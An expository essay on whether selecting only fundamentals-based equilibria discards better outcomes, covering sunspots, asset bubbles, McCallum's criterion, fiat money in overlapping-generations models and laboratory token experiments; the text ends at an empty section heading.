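# Whether a rule that admits only fundamental equilibria discards socially better outcomes

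## What a fundamentals-only rule excludes, and when exclusion is a loss

In an economic equilibrium, everyone does the best they can given what they expect, and those expectations turn out to be right. Some economies have only one equilibrium. Others have several self-fulfilling equilibria, in which people who expect an outcome act in ways that bring it about. The same people, with the same tastes and resources, would have brought about a different outcome if they had expected that one instead. Economists who find several equilibria in a model often keep the one that depends on fundamentals and exclude those that rest on expectations alone. This fundamentals-only rule makes the model easier to work with, but it may exclude an outcome that would have been better for the people concerned.

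Fundamentals are whatever would affect outcomes no matter what people expected. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) lists endowments (what people start out owning), preferences and production possibilities. A government policy such as a tax on wages is also a fundamental. Rainfall changes a farming economy's fundamentals because it changes the harvest. A coin tossed on television changes none of them, but it could move prices if enough people took heads as the signal to sell. Economists call a public random event like this a sunspot. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) explains that the name is a joking reference to the Victorian economist Jevons, who had seriously tried to trace the business cycle to the cycle of solar activity.

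A bubble is the amount by which an asset's price exceeds the discounted value of what the asset will pay or yield ("discounted" because later payments are worth less today). Fiat money pays nothing, so *Equilibrium Selection in Pure Bubble Models by Dividend Injection* (2023) counts its entire value as a bubble.

### One equation, many prices

Suppose that today's price of some asset always equals 1 plus half of the price that people expect tomorrow:

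p(t) = 1 + ½ × E[p(t+1)]

The 1 is what the asset pays its holder today, and the half is the discount on tomorrow's resale value. If the price never changes, then p = 1 + p/2, so p = 2. This is the fundamental solution because it equals the discounted value of all the payments, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

But suppose the price today is 3. A buyer will pay 3 if she expects 4 tomorrow, since 1 + 4/2 = 3. A price of 4 is reasonable if people expect 6 the day after, and 6 is reasonable if they expect 10. In general, the price can be 2 plus a term b that doubles every period, because 1 + ½(2 + 2b) = 2 + b for any b. Each buyer on this path gets exactly the return she expected. The fundamental part stays at 2, so its share of the price falls from two thirds to a half, a third and a fifth. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) shows that, in general, for assets that always pay a positive dividend, the fundamental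 share of the price falls towards zero once there is a bubble.

A sunspot can also affect the price, because the extra term only has to double on average. Suppose the price is 3 today, and everyone expects it to be 6 tomorrow if a coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. The average is 4, so 3 is the right price today. The coin has no effect on what the asset pays, but it affects the price because people expect it to.

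In that example the bubble and the sunspot occur together, but sunspots can also matter without a bubble, as they can in Cass and Shell's economy, which lasts for a finite time and has two consumption goods and no overpriced asset. Their simplest construction takes an economy with two ordinary equilibria in which nobody can insure against the sunspot. People expect one set of prices if there are sunspots and the other set if there are none, and they turn out to be right in either case. In an appendix, Cass and Shell also construct a sunspot equilibrium for an economy with only one ordinary equilibrium, so a sunspot equilibrium is not always a lottery over outcomes that were available without sunspots.

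### Fewest variables, no bubble, determinacy

In the price equation, three different tests all lead to 2, which is probably why people run them together.

One test, the economist Bennett McCallum's minimal-state-variable criterion, is based on how many state variables a solution depends on. *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models* (McCallum, 1999) sets it out in full. A state variable is something already settled, such as last year's price or this year's harvest, that helps to determine the current outcome. The constant price of 2 depends on none. The bubble path can be written as p(t) = 2p(t−1) − 2, so yesterday's price determines today's, although it does not appear in the original equation. Yesterday's price has an effect only because people expect it to, and McCallum excludes solutions like that. Some models do contain a past value, for instance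 when a central bank sets money growth according to last period's inflation. Counting variables may then leave two candidates, in which case McCallum keeps the one where past inflation drops out once the bank stops responding to it.

The no-bubble test compares an asset's price with the value of the payments behind it. McCallum believes that his criterion always finds the bubble-free solution, but he offers this as a conjecture that someone might refute. He also discusses a difficult case from Froot and Obstfeld, a solution that uses only the single permitted variable but is non-linear in it. He responded by requiring solutions to be linear, and admits he would have included this in the original definition had he seen the need. In some economies, no equilibrium passes the no-bubble test. *Bubble Necessity Theorem* (2023) considers an asset whose dividends grow more slowly than the economy.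 If its price equalled its fundamental value, the asset would in time become negligible relative to people's incomes, and they would end up living on their own endowments. When the interest rate in that no-trade state is below the growth rate of dividends, the present value of the dividends is infinite. No asset can have an infinite price, so no fundamental equilibrium exists.

An equilibrium is determinate if no other equilibrium path stays close to it. For linear models, McCallum (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Determinate and MSV Solutions in Linear RE Models*, calls a solution determinate if it is the only one that does not explode. The price of 2 is determinate because a path that starts at 2.01 satisfies the equation but moves steadily away. If the equation is instead p(t) = 2 × E[p(t+1)] − 2, a constant price of 2 is still a solution and still needs no state variable. But a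 path from any other starting price, such as 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, is also a solution and converges to 2. The fewest-variables test therefore still selects 2, although no solution is determinate.

The two tests can also select different solutions. McCallum shows that in models with one variable, if only one solution is stable, it is always the one with the fewest state variables. He found counterexamples in models with two variables, and he explains how to construct more by joining a model in which every solution explodes to one with many stable solutions, using very weak links. The combined model has exactly one stable solution, but his criterion selects a different solution, which explodes.

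*Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* disputes that the criterion adds much, arguing that McCallum's technique fails to yield a unique bounded solution wherever the usual stability conditions fail. McCallum maintains that his solution is unique by construction. It is unique by his definition, but much of that uniqueness comes from the tie-break and the insistence on linearity.

### What the criterion is for

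McCallum claims two uses for his criterion. It classifies solutions, so that a researcher who wants to leave bubbles out of a study knows which solution to work with. It is also the basis for a hypothesis that actual market outcomes are generally free of bubbles.

Neither is a claim about welfare, as McCallum's argument against a rival criterion makes fairly plain. John Taylor had proposed selecting the solution in which the variable of interest fluctuates least. McCallum objected that low variance is a social goal, which no individual in the market has any reason to pursue. The same objection would apply to selecting an equilibrium because it is good for people. So anyone who cites McCallum's criterion as evidence that the excluded outcomes are worse has added a premise he did not supply.

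The hypothesis itself is unsettled. McCallum grants that general equilibrium theory gives no general reason to rule bubbles out, and his argument for plausibility depends on how one counts the possibilities. In his example, the bubble-free solution is one of two possible values of a key coefficient but a single point on a continuum of possible starting prices, and he says it is unclear which count is relevant. He later argued that people could learn their way to the bounded equilibrium and not to the explosive ones. Cochrane (2009) replied that this assumes people can observe the central bank's policy shocks directly, and that the result reverses without that assumption. Shell cites work by Michael Woodford in which, under some plausible assumptions, people learn to believe in sunspots.

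### Who applies the rule

A modeller who applies a fundamentals-only rule is choosing which equilibria to study. If she concludes that an asset's price is 2 when it actually trades at 3, she is wrong, but the price stays at 3 and the asset's owners are as rich as before. Her mistake can still do harm if someone acts on it. Tille (2010), in *Discussion of "Indeterminacy, Causality, and the Foundations of Monetary Policy Analysis"*, points out that a policy appropriate in one equilibrium may be inadequate in another. Any harm then comes from the policy, since excluding an equilibrium from a model does not itself change the economy.

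A policymaker who applies the rule tries to prevent certain outcomes. If a government offers to sell the asset at 2 in any quantity, and can supply it, the price cannot follow the path through 3, 4 and 6. This prevents any benefits of that path as well as any harms, and the policy used to prevent it may itself be harmful. Shell describes one such policy, from a model by Bruce Smith, in which the government holds prices to a target path by standing ready to exchange money for interest-bearing assets. This makes the economy immune to sunspots but substantially inefficient, while other policies that target the price level waste less but leave some sunspot risk. In another model, by Todd Keister, a policymaker who worries about inequality may accept some sunspot volatility to redistribute income.

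When people act on an AI's predictions, the designer of the predictor is in the same position as a policymaker. If the designer forbids the predictor to choose among self-fulfilling answers, people read a different forecast, or none, and may act differently. A fundamentals-only rule can therefore discard something real only when a policymaker or such a designer applies it.

### A game the rule cannot settle

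The price equation describes prices but not people's welfare, so it can't show whether a bubble leaves anyone better off. A small game is more useful here because it specifies each person's payoff. Ana and Ben each decide, without talking, whether to invest in a joint project. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben invests | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana invests** | 9, 9 | 0, 3 |
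| **Ana holds back** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Ana expects Ben to invest, she gets 9 by investing and 3 by holding back, so she invests. If she expects him to hold back, she gets 0 by investing and 3 by holding back, so she holds back. Ben's position is the same. Both investing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is neither investing. (There is a third, in which each privately invests with probability one third. It is worth 3 to each of them on average, no better than doing nothing.)

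A fundamentals-only rule admits both the equilibrium that gives Ana and Ben 9 each and the one that gives them 3 each, so it cannot help choose between them. Neither equilibrium uses a sunspot or any other state variable, neither involves a bubble because there is no asset, and no other equilibrium lies close to either. If the rule is read more strictly, as requiring the payoffs alone to determine which equilibrium occurs, it excludes both and leaves Ana and Ben with none.

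The rule does exclude equilibria that depend on a coin toss. Suppose Ana and Ben watch a public coin toss, invest on heads and hold back on tails. Each follows the coin because each expects the other to, just as in Cass and Shell's lottery over two ordinary equilibria, and each gets 6 on average. Forbidding this leaves each of them 3 better off if they both invest instead, and 3 worse off if they both hold back. Whether excluding an equilibrium is a loss therefore depends on what happens in its place, which the rule does not determine.

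The usual standard for such comparisons is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, such as going from 3 each to 9 each. When chance is involved, the result can depend on when the change is judged. A change is a Pareto improvement ex ante, before chance has decided who gets what, if it raises someone's expected well-being and lowers nobody's. The ex post standard is applied to how people actually end up. The coin is better than mutual holding back by both standards, since it leads to 9 each or, at worst, the same 3 each.

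The two standards give different results for other lotteries. Suppose two people each have 4 units of well-being for certain, and someone offers to replace this with a fair coin toss that gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. Both gain ex ante, because each now expects 5, but the loser is 4 units worse off ex post.

Cass and Shell illustrate the ex post view with a man who is born after the sunspots have appeared and receives a meagre share. The planner tells him that he would have had plenty if there had been no sunspots, and that on average he was well treated. This doesn't satisfy him, because he was born into the world with sunspots. The ex post standard counts the same person born in different states of the world as different people, and by that standard every market equilibrium in their model is efficient, including those in which sunspots matter. By the ex ante standard, the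 equilibria in which sunspots matter are inefficient. People in the model dislike risk and goods are divisible, so everyone would have preferred, beforehand, to get the average of the two outcomes for certain. Cass and Shell write that anyone who accepts the ex ante standard should be sympathetic to policies that counteract sunspots, though they add in a footnote that they tend not to find that standard compelling.

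## Fiat money, whose value rests on being accepted

Fiat money can't be consumed, pays no interest, and can't be exchanged for gold at a central bank. People accept it because they expect others to accept it later, so Hornstein and Krusell call it a bubble in their textbook chapter *Money*. If everyone expected others to refuse it, they would be right to refuse it too. Valued money and worthless money are therefore both self-fulfilling equilibria. Unlike Ana and Ben's project, which involved no asset, money is an asset with a price, so a fundamentals-only rule can choose between the two equilibria.

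### Samuelson's economy

In 1958 the economist Paul Samuelson showed how a useless object could make everyone better off. In his model each person lives for two periods. Every period has one young generation and one old one, and new generations keep arriving forever. Suppose each generation is one person, who has 3 goods when young and 1 when old. The goods spoil, so she can't save any. Her lifetime utility is ln(c1) + ln(c2), where c1 is what she eats when young and c2 is what she eats when old. Each extra good in a period adds less utility than the one before, so she would like to eat the same amount in both periods.

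She has nobody to do this with. The old person will be dead before a loan is due, and the next young person isn't born yet. So everyone eats 3 and then 1, for a utility of ln 3 + ln 1 = 1.10.

Now suppose that the first old person owns some pieces of paper, and everyone expects the whole stock of paper to buy 1 good in every period. A young person sells 1 good for the paper and eats 2. When she is old, she uses the paper to buy 1 good from the next young person and again eats 2. Her utility is ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. The first old person eats 2 goods instead of 1 and gives up only paper. Everyone gains, so this is a Pareto improvement.

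The money adds no goods. There are still 4 in each period, and the young person gives one of them to the old person in exchange for the money. The first old person receives a good without having given one up, and because there is no last period, nobody has to give one up without receiving one later. If everyone knew when the world would end, the last young person would refuse the money, so the young person before her would refuse it too, and so on back to the start. Hornstein and Krusell give this argument for any economy with a known last period. They also show that in an economy of families who plan forever, money still has no value if its only use is to store wealth.

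The gain also depends on when in life people have goods. If they had 1 good when young and 3 when old, nobody young would want to save, and the only equilibrium would be one in which money is worthless. Hornstein and Krusell show that this equilibrium would be efficient, so a fundamentals-only rule would not discard a better outcome. In the economy where people have 3 goods when young and 1 when old, every equilibrium is inefficient except the one in which money keeps a constant positive value.

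### How money can drain away

Many other equilibria lie between valued and worthless money. Let m(t) be the number of goods that the whole stock of money buys in period t (economists call this real balances). The young person buys all the money, so she eats 3 − m(t) goods. When she is old, she sells it for m(t+1) goods and eats 1 + m(t+1). Each good she spends on money therefore returns m(t+1)/m(t) goods.

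She buys money until giving up a little more food now would cost her as much utility as the return would give her later. With logarithmic utility, a little extra food is worth 1/c to someone who eats c, so

1 / (3 − m(t)) = [m(t+1) / m(t)] × 1 / (1 + m(t+1))

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in m(t+1) gives

m(t+1) = m(t) / (3 − 2m(t))

If m never changes, then either m = 0 or 3 − 2m = 1, which means m = 1. These are the two steady states, worthless money and money that always buys one good. But suppose that money starts out worth 0.9:

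| Period | Value of all money | The young person eats | and later, when old | Lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

After this, the value of money falls by roughly two thirds every period but never reaches zero. Everyone on this path forecasts that value correctly. The young person in period 0, for example, buys less money because she expects its value to fall from 0.90 to 0.75, and it does. Hornstein and Krusell point out that because the money supply does not grow, such paths contradict, at least in theory, Milton Friedman's claim that high inflation can only come from a growing money supply.

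Any starting value between 0 and 1 begins a path like this. A starting value above 1 doesn't work. From 1.1 the equation leads to 1.375 and then to 5.5, but the young person has only 3 goods to pay with.

Even the draining path is better for everyone than having no money, though only slightly better for later generations. Hornstein and Krusell state more generally that a higher starting value (up to 1) gives every generation higher utility. The equilibrium in which money is worthless from the start is therefore the worst one for everyone in this economy.

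With two currencies there are even more equilibria, and people no longer agree on how to rank them. Hornstein and Krusell explain a result by John Kareken and Neil Wallace: if both currencies are valued and neither one's supply grows, their exchange rate must be constant but can be any number. Suppose some of the first old people hold only red notes and the others only blue ones, and all the notes together always buy 1 good per person. The exchange rate then determines how the first old people share the gain. Later generations don't care, because both notes give the same return. Changing the exchange rate makes one group richer and the other poorer, so it is never a Pareto improvement. But every one of these equilibria is a Pareto improvement on worthless money. Excluding them all because fundamentals don't determine which one occurs would harm both groups and everyone born later.

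### What each test selects

The no-bubble test selects the equilibrium in which money is worthless, because all of fiat money's value is a bubble. If a government enforced this result, say by banning payment in unbacked paper, it would take a good from the first old person and lower everyone else's utility from 1.39 to 1.10.

Counting state variables excludes the draining paths, because on those paths last period's value determines this period's. It can't choose between the two steady states, since both are constants and so have the same number of state variables. McCallum (1982), in *The Role of Overlapping-Generations Models in Monetary Economics*, applied his criterion to a similar model and still arrived at valued money because of the variable he chose. He solved for a finite price level, the amount of money that buys one good, which excludes worthless money because its price level is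 infinite. He grants in a footnote that the equilibrium with worthless money also exists.

McCallum also reserves the word "bubble" for the paths on which money's value drains away. By the usual definition, money that always buys one unit of goods is a bubble too. His criterion therefore selects a bubble here, although he conjectured that it would always find the bubble-free solution.

The determinacy test selects the steady state in which money has value. If money is worth 0.99 instead of 1, the gap roughly triples every period, so no other path stays close to m = 1. Near zero, a small positive value shrinks by about two thirds each period, so a family of paths converges on worthless money. The no-bubble test selects the steady state with worthless money, which is worse for people here.

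That seems to be luck, because the result changes if the old person has no goods of her own. A young person with logarithmic utility then saves half of her 3 goods whatever the return, so money is worth either 1.5 or nothing, and the paths on which money gradually loses its value disappear. The equilibrium with worthless money is now determinate too, even though it would leave the old with nothing to eat. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *On Equilibrium Determinacy in Overlapping Generations Models with Money*, credit the general condition to José Scheinkman, who published it in 1980, and ask whether it carries over to economies in which people can invest.

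### When people can also invest

In Samuelson's model, young people can save only by holding money. Jean Tirole's 1985 paper *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* lets them put their wages into either productive capital or a useless asset such as money. Without the useless asset, they may build so much capital that one unit invested returns less than one unit. If the population is constant, this is wasteful, because everyone could consume more if everyone invested less. A bubble, meaning a positive price for the useless asset, absorbs part of the excess saving. The amount of capital then falls and its return rises until capital and the bubble earn the same return.

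A small farm economy shows the gain from money. Suppose each person has 7 goods when young and none when old, and can plant some of them as seed. The first good she plants yields 2 goods, and each further good yields half a good. Without money, she plants 2 goods and eats 5 when young and 2.5 when old, for a utility of 2.53. If money keeps its value, she plants 1 good, buys 2 goods' worth of money, and eats 4 in each period, for a utility of 2.77. She gains because she buys money instead of planting a second good, which would return only half a good.

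Hirano and Toda show that in an economy with production, the utility function no longer settles whether the steady state with worthless money is determinate. For any utility function, they can construct one technology that makes it determinate and another that makes it indeterminate. In their construction, the outcome depends on the return to capital when money is worthless. If a unit invested returns less than one unit, a family of paths with valued money converges to that state, as in Samuelson's economy. If it returns more than one unit, only one path leads there, and money is worthless all along it. The steady state with valued money, if there is one, is determinate under fairly weak conditions. One sufficient condition is that old people's relative risk aversion (a measure of how fast extra consumption loses its appeal) is at most 1, its value for logarithmic utility.

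The case in which money can help is also narrower than Samuelson's example suggests. In one standard version of Hirano and Toda's model, capital earns a fixed share of output. If people save half their wages and capital wears out within a generation, their formula implies that a steady state with valued money exists only when that share is below a third. They cite evidence that capital is harder to substitute for labour in real economies than this version assumes. When substitution is harder, there are two steady states without valued money whenever valued money is possible. Many paths converge on one of these, but every path that starts near the other moves away from it, so a modeller who uses determinacy to exclude only equilibria with close neighbours could not exclude the second.

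Whether real economies save too much is an open question. Obstfeld and Rogoff (2021), in *Revisiting speculative hyperinflations in monetary models*, note that since the Second World War, national income in the United States and other industrial countries has consistently grown faster than the interest rate their governments pay. That is what one would expect if saving were excessive. They also cite François Geerolf's argument that it is excessive across industrial economies. But governments may also be able to borrow cheaply because people find bonds convenient to hold, in which case the low rate is weak evidence about the return on productive investments such as factories.

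The first argument against bubbles is that they can burst. Suppose money in Samuelson's economy has always bought one good, and one day the young unexpectedly refuse it. The person who is old that day gave up a good for her money and gets nothing back. She has eaten 2 goods when young and 1 when old, for a utility of 0.69, when she would have had 1.10 if nobody had ever used money.

People who know that money might collapse will hold less of it. If the chance of collapse is 40% every period, the same calculation as before gives money a value of 0.5 while it lasts. A young person then eats 2.5 now and later eats 1.5 if money survives or 1 if it collapses. Her expected utility is 1.16, compared with 1.10 without money, so she gains ex ante. In this economy, a buyer who judges the risk correctly can never lose ex ante, because she could choose to buy no money. A buyer who holds money when it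 collapses has a utility of only 0.92, so she loses ex post. If the chance of collapse is two thirds or more, nobody buys money.

This defence of risky bubbles assumes that money doesn't affect people who don't hold it, which can be false when money displaces investment. Suppose that in the farm economy every good planted also improves the soil and gives the next generation one more good when young. Of each person's 7 goods, 5 are her own and 2 come from the previous generation's planting. Planters ignore this benefit because it goes to someone else. When money is introduced, people plant 1 good instead of 2, so later generations start with 6. In the new steady state, each person holds 1.5 goods' worth of money and eats 3.5 goods in each period. Her utility is 2.51, compared with 2.53 without money. The people alive when money is introduced gain, and everyone born afterwards loses a little.

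So a ban on bubbles would help later generations in the second farm economy and hurt everyone in the first. The no-bubble test gives the same result for both because it depends only on what the asset pays, not on the investment it displaces.

### Money as a means of trade

McCallum also objected that Samuelson's model isn't a model of money, because it leaves out money's main function, which is to help people trade. He proposed a test. If money serves as a medium of exchange, an economy that uses it should be able to have more total consumption or leisure, with the same capital, than it could under barter. Samuelson's economy has 4 goods per period whether or not money is valued, so money there is only a store of value. McCallum admits that he has no conclusive direct evidence for his premise, since probably no whole economy has ever switched abruptly from barter to money, but he finds it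 hard to believe that anyone would doubt it.

McCallum argues that the omission matters because it produces some of the model's strangest results. If people can store goods, and the money supply grows faster than stored goods decay, storing goods gives a better return than holding money, and money becomes worthless. Allowing for economic growth as well, McCallum estimates that permanent money growth of around 10% a year would be enough to cause this. Real currencies have kept some value through much faster money growth. Kareken and Wallace replied that the model assumes everyone is certain the policy will never change, which makes it hard to test against real cases. Money no longer becomes worthless in this way if it also saves people time. McCallum suggests a formula in which shopping takes less time the more money a person carries, so that people hold some money even when other assets give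 a better return.

This gives money a useful service, which might count as a fundamental, but the service seems to depend on acceptance as well. Hornstein and Krusell describe a model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright in which money becomes useful through trade itself. There are three kinds of people. The first kind makes good 1 and wants good 2, the second makes good 2 and wants good 3, and the third makes good 3 and wants good 1. People meet in pairs at random, and nobody keeps records of past trades. Whenever two people meet, at most one of them wants what the other makes, so direct barter never suits both. Goods can serve as a means of payment, but they are burdensome to store. A worthless token that is easy to store can serve instead, provided people expect others to accept it. The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever accepts the token, so it doesn't make trade any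 easier.

McCallum's formula does not show this, because the time a person saves depends on how much money she carries and not on whether shopkeepers will take it. Kareken and Wallace had criticised such formulas for leaving out why people use money, and McCallum concedes that the criticism has considerable merit. McCallum's objection is still relevant to the losses from a fundamentals-only rule, because if money makes trade easier as well as storing value, people lose more when it becomes worthless.

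### Can a small promise keep money valuable?

A government might avoid the choice between the two equilibria by making the bad one impossible. Obstfeld and Rogoff have argued since 1983 that a very small amount of backing is enough. The government promises to buy money at a very low fixed price, and raises taxes to pay for it if anyone sells. They add that even a small chance of a small payment would work. Deposit insurance similarly relies on a promise that may never have to be kept.

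Suppose that the government in the economy above will always pay 0.01 goods for the whole stock of money, a hundredth of what it buys when all goes well. On the path that starts at 0.9, money would be worth 0.012 in period 6 and 0.004 in period 7. But nobody would sell it for 0.004 when the government pays 0.01. The buyer in period 6 therefore expects a better return than the path allowed for and is willing to pay more. The same reasoning raises the price in period 5 and every earlier period, so money can't start at 0.9. Money can't settle at the floor of 0.01 either. If people expected it to hold its value there, each young person would want a whole good's worth of money, a hundred times what the entire stock is worth. The only path left is the one where the stock of money always buys 1 good, and on that path nobody asks the government to pay.

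Money backed in this way still fails the no-bubble test. The promise is worth at most 0.01, so at least 99% of money's value is a bubble. But valued money is now the only equilibrium, so a modeller who excluded it would have none left.

John Cochrane disagrees. According to Obstfeld and Rogoff, he asks how an offer of one kernel of corn for a billion dollars could destroy an equilibrium. He describes a collapse in which everyone sells all their money to the government on the same day, the government pays the guaranteed price, and nobody uses money from the next day on.

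Obstfeld and Rogoff reply that the promise still holds the next day, so anyone who had kept a note would own something valuable. In the overlapping-generations version, a young person can offer the old person slightly more for her money than the 0.01 goods the government would pay. The young person gains because, with 3 goods now and 1 later, a little extra food in old age is worth three times as much to her as the same amount today, and she can always sell the money to the government when she is old. Both gain from the trade, so Cochrane's collapse isn't an equilibrium.

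They argue that Cochrane has changed the model without saying so. In their model, the benefit a person gets from holding money depends only on how much she holds and what it buys, whereas in his, money is useless to anyone if nobody else holds it. They concede that with this change a collapse is always possible in theory, because a government can keep the price from falling below its floor but may not be able to make people trade with money.

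Cochrane's version seems closer to what money is for. Samuelson's savers need only one buyer in the next period, and the government can be that buyer. Someone who uses money to shop needs most shops to accept it, and a promise to buy it back for almost nothing doesn't ensure that they will. So the promise protects money as a store of value better than it protects money as a medium of exchange, the role McCallum said the model left out.

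Obstfeld and Rogoff offer several replies to the changed model. The shops, tills and habits that support the use of money don't disappear overnight. A merchant has no reason to refuse a note if he can always sell it to the government. When Zimbabwe's currency collapsed, people switched to a foreign one, and Obstfeld and Rogoff think they would also have used a credibly backed domestic currency. The Zimbabwean case does show that people want some money, but not that they will keep accepting a particular one. Taxation is probably the most important reply. A government collects and spends a great deal, and if it insists on its own currency for both, that currency stays useful for dealing with the government even when nobody else takes it. Obstfeld and Rogoff show that this rules out the collapse even in the changed model, but it requires much more than a token promise.

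Cochrane also doubts that the government would stick to its offer. After a severe inflation, he argues, people would want more money and the government would want to sell it to them, so a promise to buy money but never sell it isn't credible. Obstfeld and Rogoff answer that the government loses nothing important by keeping the promise, and that it could always issue a little new currency if people ran out. A promise to sell without limit as well could be more dangerous, because speculators can exhaust the reserves behind it. Obstfeld and Rogoff leave a full analysis of the government's incentives to others, so their result holds for governments that can commit.

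Both sides accept that money with no backing could collapse on expectations alone. Obstfeld and Rogoff remark that such collapses are rarely if ever seen, and that real hyperinflations start when governments print money to cover large deficits. That record is reassuring about modern currencies, though all of them are backed by taxation and courts.

### Worthless tokens in the laboratory

Economists have also tested tokens with no backing in experiments. Duffy and Puzzello (2013), in *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, formed groups of 6 or 14 subjects, who earned points by consuming and lost points by producing. Each period, a computer randomly paired them and assigned one to be the consumer and the other the producer. The consumer proposed a quantity of a good and could also offer tokens in return, and the producer accepted or refused. Everyone then met in a central market, where they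 could trade tokens for another good and restore their holdings. According to Duffy and Puzzello (2011), *Gift versus Monetary Exchange*, slides from an earlier stage of the project, subjects were told in the instructions that the tokens had no redemption value, and they earned $23.54 on average for two and a quarter hours.

In theory, these groups did not need tokens. Each producer could have given the good away as long as everyone else did, and any refusal would have spread through the group until nobody produced. If people are patient enough, some of these gift equilibria are better for everyone than using tokens, because a producer who accepts a token has to wait before she can spend it. One of them gives the best possible outcome. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever trades.

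Subjects included the tokens in between 80% and 100% of proposals, and quantities and prices were close to what the theory predicts for an economy with money. In other sessions without tokens, subjects traded only small quantities, closer to no trade than to the best outcome. Welfare was significantly higher with tokens, although no group came near the best outcome with or without them. The results were similar when Duffy and Puzzello allowed several rounds of bargaining or changed how the central market worked. They conclude that money helped by giving people something to coordinate on, since there were infinitely many ways to run the group on gifts but only one equilibrium with money.

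These subjects had all used money since childhood, so the experiment can't show how a society without money would discover it. The benefit also varied across studies. Camera and Casari (2011), in *The coordination value of monetary exchange*, report that worthless tokens helped strangers coordinate on cooperation where a norm of punishing cheats never took hold. But Duffy and Puzzello note that this experiment's groups had only four people and that tokens did not raise the average rate of cooperation. Camera (2021), in *Introducing New Forms of Digital Money*, tested tokens that paid interest. In theory these should have improved on plain tokens, but they prevented a stable monetary system from forming, and trade and welfare fell.

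In a second experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, Duffy and Puzzello (2014) changed the rules halfway through. When they doubled the number of tokens in some groups without warning, prices roughly doubled and trade stayed the same. When they halved the number instead, prices didn't fall in proportion. In other groups they removed the tokens altogether, and trade and welfare dropped sharply.

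Groups that began without tokens and received them halfway through started to use them, but they traded no more than before and were no better off. Duffy and Puzzello think these groups had already settled into a habit of trading very little. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a policymaker who blocks a useful convention and later allows it may not recover what people would have gained by starting with it.

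## Sunspots that act as lotteries when goods cannot be divided

Excluding valued money makes everyone in Samuelson's economy worse off. The case for excluding sunspots starts out much stronger, because everyone in Cass and Shell's economy would have preferred, beforehand, to get the average of the outcomes for certain. In *Introduction to Sunspots and Lotteries*, Prescott and Shell (2002) point out that ignoring sunspots allows the same kind of Pareto improvement in any strictly convex economy, where goods are perfectly divisible and people prefer the average of two different bundles to either one.

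### Averaging out the coin

Suppose Ana and Ben have 4 loaves between them. If a coin lands heads, Ana gets 3 loaves and Ben gets 1. If it lands tails, the amounts are swapped. Each person's utility from c loaves is ln(c), so each has an expected utility of ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 1 = 0.55. If each instead gets the average of these amounts, 2 loaves, however the coin lands, the total is still 4 loaves and each has a utility of ln 2 = 0.69.

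Cass and Shell prove the same thing for any number of people. Let π be the probability of heads. In place of the gamble, each person receives

x̄ = π × x(heads) + (1 − π) × x(tails)

Giving each person the average of what they receive on heads and tails is feasible. The amounts people receive add up to no more than the total endowment on either outcome, so the averages don't exceed it either. This step relies on the coin changing no fundamental. If the harvest were 6 loaves in a good year and 2 in a dry year, nobody could hand out the average of 4 loaves in the dry year.

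People also like the average better, because they dislike risk:

u(x̄) > π × u(x(heads)) + (1 − π) × u(x(tails))

for everyone whose consumption depended on the coin. Anyone whose consumption did not depend on it gets the same as before.

If everyone can trade on the coin before the toss and agrees on the odds, trading removes the gamble, because people who dislike risk won't take opposite sides of a bet, even a fair one. In Cass and Shell's economy, sunspots can matter because some people are born too late to insure against them.

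The agreement about odds matters. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 2 loaves each, but Ana thinks heads has a 60% chance and Ben thinks tails has a 60% chance. They will bet 0.4 of a loaf. By her own odds, Ana's expected utility is 0.6 ln 2.4 + 0.4 ln 1.6 = 0.71 with the bet and 0.69 without it, and Ben's is the same by his. Cass and Shell show that sunspots are bound to matter when beliefs differ like this. A ban on the bet would make both worse off in their own estimation, although they can't both be right. If the coin is fair, the bet lowers each one's expected utility to 0.67.

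### Removing the sunspot does not produce the average

The averaging argument proves that a better allocation exists, but not that people will get it once the sunspot is gone. Kajii (2006), in *Welfare Gains and Losses in Sunspot Equilibria*, studies an economy in which this difference matters. People borrow and lend in money, so what a repayment is worth in goods depends on next year's prices, which can depend on a sunspot.

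Suppose a lender has 4 loaves this year and none next year, and a borrower has none this year and 4 next year. Each gets utility ln(c) from eating c loaves in a year. Without sunspots, the lender lends 2 loaves and gets 2 back. Both then eat 2 loaves each year, and each has a utility of 1.39 over the two years.

Now suppose everyone expects prices to follow a coin, so that the repayment buys 1 loaf on heads and 2.5 on tails. The lender still lends 2 loaves, because she has no food of her own next year and so saves half whatever the return. The borrower still wants to borrow exactly 2. The results are:

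| | Eats this year | Next year, heads | Next year, tails | Expected utility | Utility without the sunspot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lender** | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| **Borrower** | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.39 |

The risk makes borrowing less attractive, so the borrower will keep borrowing 2 loaves only if he repays less on average. His average repayment falls from 2 loaves to 1.75, which more than makes up for the risk, so he gains. The lender bears a risk too, but gets a lower return.

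Kajii separates these two effects in a more general model. The risk always lowers a household's utility, while the change in the average return helps borrowers and hurts savers, or the reverse. He shows that small sunspots make every saver, every borrower, or everyone worse off. Any gains tend to go to borrowers. Goenka and Préchac had earlier found that borrowers gain in a symmetric two-person version of the model if people are prudent enough, meaning roughly that they save more when the future becomes riskier.

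The average of the two outcomes would give the borrower 2.25 loaves next year and the lender 1.75, and both would prefer that to the gamble. But a central bank that only stabilises prices gives them 2 loaves each, which lowers the borrower's utility by 0.06. To make both better off, it would also have to move a quarter of a loaf from the lender to the borrower. So excluding sunspots can hurt somebody even in a convex economy.

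### One concert ticket with two owners

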